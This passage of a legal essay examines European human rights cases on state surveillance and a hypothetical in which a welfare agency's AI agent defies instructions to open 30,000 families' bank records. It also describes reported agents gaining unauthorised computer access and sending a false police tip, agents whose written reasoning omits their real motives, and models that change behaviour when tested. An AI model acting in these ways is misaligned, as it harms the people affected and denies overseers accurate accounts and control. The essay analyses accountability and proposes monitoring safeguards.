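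In June 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law that critics call "Super SyRI". It lets four types of partnership between public bodies combine and analyse personal data, in some cases with private organisations. The law deals mainly with organised crime, financial crime and people with complex care and safety problems, so it does not simply replace SyRI's search for benefit fraud. But it gives a new legal basis for combining files from many authorities, the practice that worried SyRI's opponents. The court in The Hague had ruled only on the SyRI statute, so parliament was free to pass another.

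### Practices that continued under better rules

Britain had replaced its old interception law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 before the Grand Chamber ruled on the old one in *Big Brother Watch*. The Committee ended its supervision on 11 December 2024. The Council of Europe's *United Kingdom*, an announcement of the decision, credits these changes:

- A senior judge must approve a bulk interception warrant after the minister has authorised it.
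- The application must specify every operational purpose for which analysts may select material.
- A second official must confirm the choice before an analyst first targets an identifiable person with a strong selector.
- The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve searches aimed at confidential journalistic material or sources, under an order made in 2024.

These changes closely follow the defects the judges identified, except that the judges wanted applications to describe the categories of selectors. The approving judge can learn from an operational purpose why the agency wants to search, but not how it will pick out messages.

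Privacy International reports that the government later acknowledged, in a friendly settlement with two applicants, that the old regime had violated Articles 8 and 10. None of this required GCHQ to stop bulk interception, which the Grand Chamber had allowed.

In 2024 Parliament also passed the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act, which made it easier for intelligence agencies to keep large sets of personal data in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". The agencies had complained that the stricter procedure slowed their work, including the training of machine-learning models. *Big Brother Watch* did not concern such datasets, so the change was no obstacle to closing the case.

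An older British case is a reason for caution about closures in general, because the Committee accepted a reform that later failed in court. In *Liberty and Others* (2008), the Court found that a 1985 interception law was too unclear. The Committee ended its supervision with a resolution, the Council of Europe's *Liberty and Others against the United Kingdom* (2011). By then Britain had replaced the 1985 law with the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which was in force when GCHQ ran the programme that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. The Grand Chamber found the 2000 Act defective in 2021.

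Sweden had much less to correct after *Centrum för rättvisa*, because the judges accepted most of its system. By July 2026 it had no case under enhanced supervision, which means that the other governments were not treating the judgment as a priority at that point. This does not prove that Sweden fixed every defect.

British police used facial recognition much more after *Bridges*. South Wales Police estimated that it had scanned 500,000 faces in 50 deployments during 2017 and 2018. The Metropolitan Police alone scanned 4.2 million in 2025, by Big Brother Watch's count. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten new camera vans for seven more police forces, and in December it began consulting on a specific legal framework for the technology.

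It is unclear how much of this growth the ruling caused, because the software also became more accurate. But the ruling set out what a lawful policy needed to contain, and the Metropolitan Police won *Thompson* with a policy that met those requirements. The public also gained tighter watchlists and a duty on forces to check for bias. Ed Bridges had wanted the cameras gone, so he probably sees the result as a defeat.

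### Practices that barely changed

Hungary had one of the simplest judgments to carry out. In *Szabó and Vissy*, the Court ruled against a system in which the justice minister, rather than a judge or another independent body, approved secret surveillance for national security. The government accepted in 2017 that the law needed to change. In an interim resolution in March 2023, the Committee of Ministers expressed "deepest concern" that Hungary had sent no written information on the reform almost seven years after the judgment became final, according to The Budapest Times. The Council of Europe's *The Committee of Ministers urges Hungary to align law on secret surveillance* (2023) summarises the resolution.

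Council of Europe officials discussed the case with ministry staff in Budapest in November 2025 (Council of Europe, *High-level visit to Hungary on the execution of the European Court’s judgments*, 2025). The Council of Europe's *Table of cases under enhanced supervision of the Committee of Ministers* (2026) listed it as still open in July 2026. By then the Court had ruled against Hungary again, in a case about a journalist, Klaudia Csikós, who had no adequate way to challenge alleged surveillance aimed at her sources.

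Hungarian ministers approved 18,906 requests for secret surveillance between 2010 and April 2026 and refused 50, or about one in every 380, according to justice ministry figures reported in Népszava's *Kiadták az adatokat, csaknem 19 ezer titkos megfigyelést engedélyeztek* (2026). The agencies may have submitted only strong requests, but nobody outside can check, and the ministry keeps no record of how many targets were journalists, lawyers or politicians.

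Hüttl (2026), in *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik*, describes about a dozen legal actions that the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union filed for journalists, activists and a lawyer whose phones had shown traces of the spyware Pegasus. The group expected to lose most of the cases but wanted to collect facts for a future reform. From the data it obtained, Hüttl concludes that the minister's control was even more of a formality than people had assumed.

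Viktor Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election. In July the justice minister still authorized surveillance, but the new government had promised to restore checks on its own power. Ten years of supervision had not secured the reform. If the new government passes it, the change of government will have brought it about, much as one helped to settle the British DNA dispute.

Bulgaria's record is more mixed. The Court first ruled against its surveillance law in 2007. The Committee closed that case in September 2023, after Bulgaria had created an oversight bureau and a way to sue. The Committee moved the unresolved questions to the *Ekimdzhiev* judgment of 2022. *Екимджиев и други срещу България* (2026), the Council of Europe's notes for the Committee's March meeting, reports that the law had hardly changed since December 2022. The Bulgarian authorities blamed political instability.

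Yet Bulgarian courts did change their practice. Judges refused 774 of 4,513 surveillance requests in 2024, or 17%, compared with about 7% in 2020. The number of people under surveillance fell from 3,042 to 2,410. One reason was that the specialised criminal courts closed, so their requests went to stricter judges in Sofia. The authorities also credited a 2023 Luxembourg Court ruling on the reasons judges must give. However, several regional courts still refused almost no requests.

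Oversight is weaker. Parliament elected a new oversight bureau in May 2025 under rules that the Strasbourg Court had criticised. All but one of its members seem to have worked for the security agency or the agency that carries out surveillance, and only one is legally qualified. In 2024 the bureau conducted 266 inspections and found no unlawful surveillance. The Committee welcomed the improvements in practice, regretted the lack of clear public rules on storing and destroying material, and asked for answers by the end of November 2026 (Council of Europe).

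Meanwhile the Court kept finding violations. A February 2026 ruling concerned agents whom the security service can place inside associations and public bodies without review by a judge. According to commentary on the ruling in Strasbourg Observers (2026), covert surveillance in Bulgaria often serves to intimidate people or collect material for blackmail.

The European Court of Human Rights decided *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* in April 2026. A caretaker interior minister had said publicly in 2021 that the authorities had been intercepting protesters' communications "nearly round the clock". Krasimir Kanev, who chaired a human rights group, asked the security agency whether it held information on him. The agency refused to say, and the Bulgarian courts upheld the refusal without looking at any files. The oversight bureau told him only that it had found no sign of unlawful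 surveillance. The European Court found that Bulgaria lacked effective safeguards to stop the agency from processing data arbitrarily, but awarded Kanev no damages.

Russia had more than six years to act on *Zakharov* before it left the Convention in September 2022. In *Podchasov*, the judges found that the security services had the same direct access to communications, which suggests that Russia had not acted. The *Glukhin* judgment came almost ten months after Russia left. The Court could still decide the case because it concerned earlier events, but Russia had already stopped answering letters. At the end of 2025, the Committee had 3,025 open cases against Russia, and the unpaid compensation exceeded €3 billion. The Committee's programme for 2026 doesn't mention *Zakharov* or *Glukhin* by name.

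A judgment against Russia could still influence other states, but Hungary ignored the lesson of *Glukhin* within two years. In 2025 Orbán's government banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify attendees, according to Reuters' *EU court says Hungary’s anti-LGBTQ rules breach law* (2026). A Strasbourg judgment formally binds only the state that lost, so the Committee could not treat the Hungarian measure as a failure to execute *Glukhin*.

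These outcomes depended less on how difficult the reform was than on whether the government was willing to act and could do so without giving up a power it valued. Britain reorganised warrants, internal approvals and protection for journalists across a secret system, while Hungary did not make the smaller change required of it, which was to give one decision to someone other than a minister.

### Time in court and the life of a model

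Even a cooperative government changes nothing until the judgment arrives. The table gives the wait in Strasbourg alone, without the earlier national proceedings.

| Case | Application | Final judgment | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Szabó and Vissy* | May 2014 | June 2016 | 2 years 1 month |
| *Glukhin* | January 2020 | October 2023 | 3 years 8 months |
| *Big Brother Watch* | September 2013 | May 2021 | 7 years 8 months |
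| *Centrum för rättvisa* | July 2008 | May 2021 | 12 years 10 months |

Execution adds to the delay. *Big Brother Watch* took more than eleven years from the first application to the end of supervision. *Szabó and Vissy*, the fastest of the four in court, was still open after twelve. The Grand Chamber decided the Czech case about Roma children and biased school tests in November 2007, and the Committee was still examining it in June 2026, more than eighteen years later.

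AI systems have no standard lifespan, but individual models do not last long. OpenAI added GPT-4 to ChatGPT in March 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Even the quickest case in the table took about two years, as long as GPT-4 was in ChatGPT. Governments tend to keep systems longer than technology companies do, but they also change them while they are in use. The Metropolitan Police changed the threshold for its facial recognition alerts twice in July 2024. By the time a court ruled on the accuracy of a particular version, that version would therefore probably no longer be in use.

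The delay matters less when the complaint concerns a database or a statute. Britain's Police National Computer has been in service since 1974, and a rule on deleting its records would have been useful in any decade since. In AI cases, a judgment requiring the police to test every new version would remain useful after the model in the case was replaced, unlike a finding that the model was too inaccurate.

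The Court can order interim measures while a case is pending, but normally only when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, such as torture after deportation. A person whom an algorithm has wrongly marked as a fraud risk would seldom qualify and would usually do better in a national court.

### Pressure on the Strasbourg Court

In May 2025 the leaders of nine countries, led by Denmark and Italy, published an open letter asking whether the Court had extended the Convention too far beyond its original intentions. They wanted more freedom to expel foreigners who commit crimes, and believed the judges' reading of the Convention prevented it. In December, 27 of the 46 member states issued a statement calling for a more restrained reading of Articles 3 and 8 in such cases. *Council of Europe Sets to Debate the Immigration Tensions* (Plachta, 2025) reports that the member states also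 unanimously took several decisions on migration and the Convention at a conference in Strasbourg that day.

They have a serious democratic argument. If a parliament dislikes how a national court has read a statute, it can usually change the statute. It cannot override a Strasbourg judgment this way, because amending the Convention requires all the other states to agree. As the judges develop the text further, they take more decisions away from voters. Turkey made a similar complaint in *Demir and Baykara* about the Court's borrowing from other international instruments.

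The Council of Europe's secretary general, Alain Berset, responded to the letter by saying that debate was healthy but that governments should not politicise the Court. The Court's president, Mattias Guyomar, told ministers in Chișinău in May 2026 that its credibility and legitimacy depend on its independence, which "must be preciously guarded, at all times" (*Court President addresses the 135th Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2026)).

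The governments also have legitimate ways to influence the law. They nominate candidates for judge, can argue their position in any important case, and can add a protocol to the Convention. Protocol 15, for example, added subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation to the preamble in 2021. Collective statements about how judges should decide a type of case are harder to defend, because the governments that sign them are also the defendants.

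The dispute has not been about surveillance or AI, and judges could give governments more room over deportation without changing anything else. But deportation cases often depend on Article 8, which also protects people from surveillance, and the doctrine under attack lets judges use new standards to interpret that article. The two subjects are most likely to meet in border control. If an immigration office used a model to assess which foreigners were dangerous, a government could cite the 2025 statement to ask for a wide margin. The applicant could reply that the drafters of the AI treaty had relied on existing courts to protect people like her.

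## AI systems that cannot be explained or that disobey: a worked case

In the cases so far, the software did roughly what officials wanted, even if badly. No human rights court seems to have ruled yet on a system that did not follow its instructions. The following hypothetical case uses the law that judges would apply.

A welfare agency in a Council of Europe state buys an AI agent from a private firm in the same country. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through long tasks by itself. Officials tell the agent to compare the benefit claims of 100,000 families with their tax records. They also tell it to leave bank records alone, because the country's benefits statute requires a judge's permission to open them. But the agent uses the agency's login, which can open them anyway. Over one weekend it opens the bank records of 30,000 families and flags 2,000 of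 them for suspected fraud. On Monday the agency suspends payments to the flagged families. Months later it finds that 1,600 of them had done nothing wrong. The reasoning the agent wrote down as it worked does not mention bank records, and neither the agency nor the firm can explain why the agent opened them.

Real agents have done comparable things. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to computers at OpenAI and at another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

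### Getting the case to court

Irena, a cleaner with two children, is one of the 1,600. She finds out because the agency's letter mentions an automated check and a newspaper later obtains an internal audit. She can also easily show that she is a victim, since the agent opened her bank records and the agency stopped her money. The 400 families who had cheated could also complain about their bank records, as could the 28,000 whose records the agent opened without flagging them.

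Irena has to go through the national courts first. A benefits tribunal restores her payments, and the government then argues in Strasbourg that she is no longer a victim. Under the Court's case law, that argument succeeds only if the national authorities have acknowledged the violation, at least in substance, and made up for it. The tribunal ruled on her payments and never considered her bank records, so she can still pursue her complaint about the records.

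### Whose act was it?

The government next argues that nobody told the agent to open anything. Governments have long made the same argument about human officials, and international law addresses it. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of rules on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. The rules are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

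Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, such as a welfare agency, is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function and whether it is national or local. Article 5 extends this to bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm that guards prisoners. Under Article 7, conduct is still the state's when the organ or body "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", as long as it was acting in its official capacity.

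Article 7 exists partly because it is hard to prove whether an agent of the state acted on orders. The Spanish government wrote in 1898 that without such a rule there would usually be no practical way to do so. The danger is greater with software, because a ministry could forbid every embarrassing act in an AI agent's instructions and then blame the agent. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), a case about interrogation in Northern Ireland, the Strasbourg Court similarly held that the authorities are strictly liable for their subordinates and cannot plead that they were unable to control them.

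So if a clerk had opened Irena's bank records against orders, the state would be responsible. It is an open question whether the same rule covers software, because the Commission wrote its rules with people in mind. Scholars disagree about this, mostly in work on autonomous weapons.

Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state is responsible only if some human conduct contributed to the breach. An operator with no real influence over a system may not supply that conduct, so she looks to the people who developed, bought or deployed it, such as those who adopted it without checking its reliability. For weapons that nobody can override once they are running, she considers even this link too weak. She would treat these weapons as acting under the state's direction or control, a separate ground of responsibility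 in Article 8.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, replies that the Commission deliberately left causation out of its rules on attribution. In her view, an official's act belongs to the state by legal rule, and an AI system is the official's tool. If officials deploy it as part of their work, the state is responsible for what it does, including what they did not intend. She also finds Boutin inconsistent for treating the decision to deploy a system as enough for attribution when someone can override it, but not when nobody can.

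On Gaeta's view, the agent resembles a police dog that bites a bystander after its handler has called it off, and nobody needs to decide whether the dog is an organ of the state. But Gupta (*Who Let the Bots Out*, Verfassungsblog, 2024) points out that Article 7 covers only the excesses of the human who deployed the system, and in Irena's case the official who started the agent followed every rule. Pacholska (*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, 2022) would close this gap by treating fully autonomous weapons much like state organs, which Gupta regards as a proposal for new law.

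The disagreement should matter less to Irena than it would to the victim of a fully autonomous weapon. Officials chose the agent, gave it a login that opened bank records, and stopped her payments because of what it reported. That should be enough human conduct even under Boutin's approach. The judges in the cases on SyRI and passenger screening also treated the software's results as the authorities' own, although that software had not disobeyed anyone.

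Governments have themselves rejected the idea that machines can take the blame. A 2024 summit on military AI produced a document affirming that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines". The Council of Europe's handbook on AI defines a system's autonomy as how far it can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a task to it. A government whose representatives approved that definition would find it awkward to argue that it was no longer responsible for the agent once the agent acted alone.

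### The firm that sold the agent

Irena does not need to show that the firm acted for the state, because the agency ran the agent itself. She would need to show this if the agency had outsourced the checks and the firm had run the agent. If a statute gave the firm the power to investigate claimants, Article 5 would treat its conduct as the state's, even where it exceeded that power. If the firm had only a contract, she would have to rely on Article 8 and prove that it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. That would be harder, because the instructions were to leave bank records alone. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, applied this test strictly in a case about the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States supported. It held that the contras' general dependence on the United States, and its support for them, did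 not make everything they did an act of the United States.

The government could also become responsible afterwards. Under Article 11, conduct becomes the state's "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts it. By suspending payments, the agency arguably adopted the firm's list of suspects. It is less clear that the agency adopted the search of the bank records, especially if officials did not yet know about it.

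Irena can also argue from Strasbourg case law. In *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), about corporal punishment at a private school, the Court held that a state cannot escape its obligations by delegating them to private bodies. The Council of Europe writes that the duty to protect people from private parties is particularly important with AI because authorities often buy it from companies.

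She could also sue the firm in her own country's courts, but the law there may be unsettled. In July 2026 an official taskforce of English lawyers concluded that ordinary contract and negligence law could deal with most accidental harm from AI. But according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the taskforce did not settle who is liable when an agent works autonomously through many steps, or when several companies' systems each contribute to the damage.

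### Should the agency have seen it coming?

If the judges accept that the state opened Irena's bank records, she should win quickly. The statute required a judge's permission and nobody had it, so the interference was not in accordance with the law. The judges would not need to ask whether the interference was necessary or why the agent opened the records. If the ban had appeared only in the agent's instructions, while the statute let officials open any bank record, the government could argue that the search was lawful. The judges would then have to examine the statute's safeguards.

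If they decide that the agent's conduct was not the state's, she has to argue that the state failed in a positive obligation to protect her. Stoyanova notes in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that such an obligation arises when the authorities knew or ought to have known about the risk. The leading case is *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. Under the *Osman* test, the police had to take reasonable steps if they knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual". The family lost because they could not show when the police should have recognised such a risk.

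That test suits a threat against a known person, and nobody could have identified Irena in advance. The cases on dangers to whole communities fit better. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), mudslides hit a town in the Caucasus after officials had received warnings but had neither repaired the town's defences nor set up an alarm system. The Court found a violation of the right to life without requiring that officials could have predicted who would die.

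The judges in *Budayeva* also drew on earlier rulings about dangerous activities, such as industrial ones, and allowed governments more leeway over natural disasters than over dangers that people create. In *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), a case about managers who released water from a reservoir and flooded homes in Vladivostok, the Court restated the duty to regulate dangerous activities. It said the regulations must be "geared to the special features of the activity in question". According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Flooding claims from Vladivostok get to Strasbourg* (2012), the Court found that the same negligence breached a positive obligation under Article 8. Irena could argue that an AI agent's special feature is that it may not follow instructions, so a rule that consists only of an instruction is not enough.

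Judges may hesitate to apply these cases to bank records because the cases involved deadly dangers. But in *I. v. Finland*, the case about the nurse's medical file, the Court has already held that a state must take practical steps to protect personal data.

The case would depend largely on how precisely the agency had to foresee the event. The government would say that nobody could have predicted that this agent would open these records on that weekend. internationallaw.blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) gives that argument some support, noting that opacity can make it extremely difficult to tell whether a system's harmful effects were foreseeable or accidental. Irena would reply that the agency only had to foresee that an agent might misuse a login. That is hard to deny after the incidents of 2026, although those incidents mostly involved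 tests of hacking skills rather than routine office work. She could also cite the AI treaty's duty to manage risks. The precaution she wants would also put little burden on the agency, which could have given the agent a login that did not open bank records.

A government might try a last defence, force majeure, which excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. Under Article 23 of the Commission's rules, a state cannot use this defence if it helped cause the situation or had assumed the risk. An agency that handed over the login would probably fail on both points.

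If opening the records was the state's act, the government must justify it, which will be difficult because the agency cannot explain it. If it was not, Irena has the harder task of proving that officials should have foreseen how a system that nobody understood would behave. Her lawyer should therefore make the first claim the main argument and use the second only as a fallback.

### What the judges can find out

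The government may have records of what the agent did and refuse to produce them. Article 38 of the Convention requires states to furnish "all necessary facilities" for the Court to examine a case, and the Court's rules allow it to draw inferences when a party withholds information. The Court has found violations of Article 38 in many cases, including *Adzhigitova and Others v. Russia* (2021), which concerned disappearances and unlawful searches by soldiers. If the government withheld the access log in Irena's case, the judges could infer that the agent had opened her bank records.

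The judges could not use that method to find out why, because a government that has handed over everything it has is not withholding an explanation, and an inference about what officials know is useless if they know nothing. They would have to work from whatever traces the agent left. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 summary by the British government's AI Security Institute, identifies four places to look for signs of what an AI system is doing. The table applies them to Irena's case.

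| What an expert could examine | What it might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions, from access logs | Which bank records it opened, and when | Gives no reason |
| The reasoning it wrote down | What it was apparently trying to do | May omit what mattered, as it did here |
| The model's internal computations | Whether the ban on bank records affected its choices | Needs the exact model and methods that are still immature |
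| Messages between agents | Whether another agent passed on an idea or a password | Exists only if several agents worked together and someone kept the messages |

The agent's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence, though judges would be most tempted to rely on it because they can read it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of new models, many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A court should therefore accept an agent's account of its motives only if the logs support it, and should not assume that the agent had no reason to open the bank records just because it wrote none down.

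An experiment might be more useful. An expert could run the same version of the agent 1,000 times on copies of the files and count how often it opened bank records. If it did so 30 times, the judges would still not know why, but they would know that the agency could have discovered the problem before using the agent on real families. The expert could then reword the ban, or take away the login, and count again. But according to UK AISI, advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. The firm may also have deleted the old version by the time anyone asks for it.

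### Who was flagged

Irena could also use statistics to prove discrimination, as the applicants did in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, the case about Roma children in special schools. Their figures raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, and the government then had to show that the difference had an objective justification unrelated to ethnic origin. The applicants did not have to prove that anyone had intended to discriminate, so this approach suits a case about a model whose decisions nobody can explain.

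Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 families belong to an ethnic minority, and that 640 of the 1,600 wrongly flagged families come from it. The agent then wrongly flagged 6.4% of minority families and about 1.1% of the others, making the minority rate six times as high. The government could not explain this by saying that the minority commits more fraud, because the figures include only families who had done nothing wrong. If it argued that minority families more often have irregular incomes, which look suspicious in tax records, it would have to show that the agent relied on income. That is difficult if nobody can say what the agent relied on.

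The weak point is the data, because many agencies do not record ethnicity, partly to protect people's privacy. Irena may have to rely on place of birth, postcodes or a survey of the 1,600 families. In *D.H.*, the Grand Chamber required statistics to be reliable and significant, but not perfect.

### After the judgment

A judgment for Irena would be easier to execute if the judges faulted the agency for giving the agent a login that opened bank records, rather than for the agent's disobedience. The diplomats on the Committee of Ministers can easily check that the new login does not open those records, but they cannot check a promise that the next agent will obey officials.

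### The same agent in an intelligence service

Suppose instead that the user is a domestic intelligence service looking for terrorist financing, and that the families learn about the search from a leak. The service is a state organ like the welfare agency, so attributing its conduct to the state is no harder. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on military cyber operations, argues that Article 4 does not depend on who or what carried out the act. But it also warns that a government can hold all the evidence needed to settle the state's responsibility and show none of it to parliament, an independent overseer or the public.

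The third link, borrowing an AI standard, fails because the AI treaty and the EU's AI Act exclude national security. Irena therefore has to rely on the surveillance judgments. Those developed largely through challenges to written laws, but the written law in her case is good because it forbids what the agent did. To win, she has to prove what happened in practice, as Zakharov did with documents from Russian courts.

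The government will probably answer that the logs are secret. In *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), brought by relatives of Polish prisoners whom the Soviet secret police murdered at Katyń in 1940, Russia refused to hand over a classified decision that closed its investigation. The European Court of Human Rights held that the refusal violated Article 38, which requires states to cooperate with the Court, but it had no competence to examine the complaint about the right to life and found no inhuman treatment of the relatives. A ruling that the government should have cooperated may therefore achieve little for Irena, and the leak may help her more.

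### A vendor abroad

In the next version, the welfare agency is again the user, but the firm is on another continent and runs the agent on its own servers. The families live in the state they are suing and the agency ordered the checks, so the jurisdiction question from *Wieder and Guarnieri* is much easier here. The Strasbourg Court cannot order the firm to produce anything, because Article 38 binds only states. But the agency's own logs show that its login was used to open the records, which is enough to prove the search unlawful. The judges could also hold the firm's silence against the government, which could have made access to the evidence a condition of the contract.

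**The fifth link, changing the practice, breaks.** The government can take away the login or cancel the contract, but it cannot repair the agent or find out whether the firm has done so. The firm may also replace the model overnight without telling anyone. If the agency depends on the product to pay benefits, cancelling the contract could hurt the families the product was meant to help. To provide a remedy, the original contract has to give the government copies of the logs, notice of every update, and a right to test new versions, and it has to require the firm to preserve the old version after an incident.

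### Families who never find out

In the last version, the agency suspends nobody and uses the flags only to decide which claims to examine more slowly. Irena's money arrives three weeks late, and she assumes the office is short of staff.

**The first link breaks because Irena does not learn that an authority has used AI.** The exception in *Klass* for people who cannot prove surveillance does not help her, because she has no reason to suspect any. Reading the statute would reassure her. A duty to notify people would not necessarily help either, because the agency can tell them only what it knows. If officials read the agent's reports and never compare them with the access logs, they may know no more than she does.

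Someone other than the agent has to monitor its access to bank records. A simple program could check each opened record against the list of judges' permissions and alert an independent inspector when a permission was missing. The banks could also notify customers whenever an authority looked at their records, with a delay where a judge had approved secrecy. Irena would then have heard about the search before the agency did.
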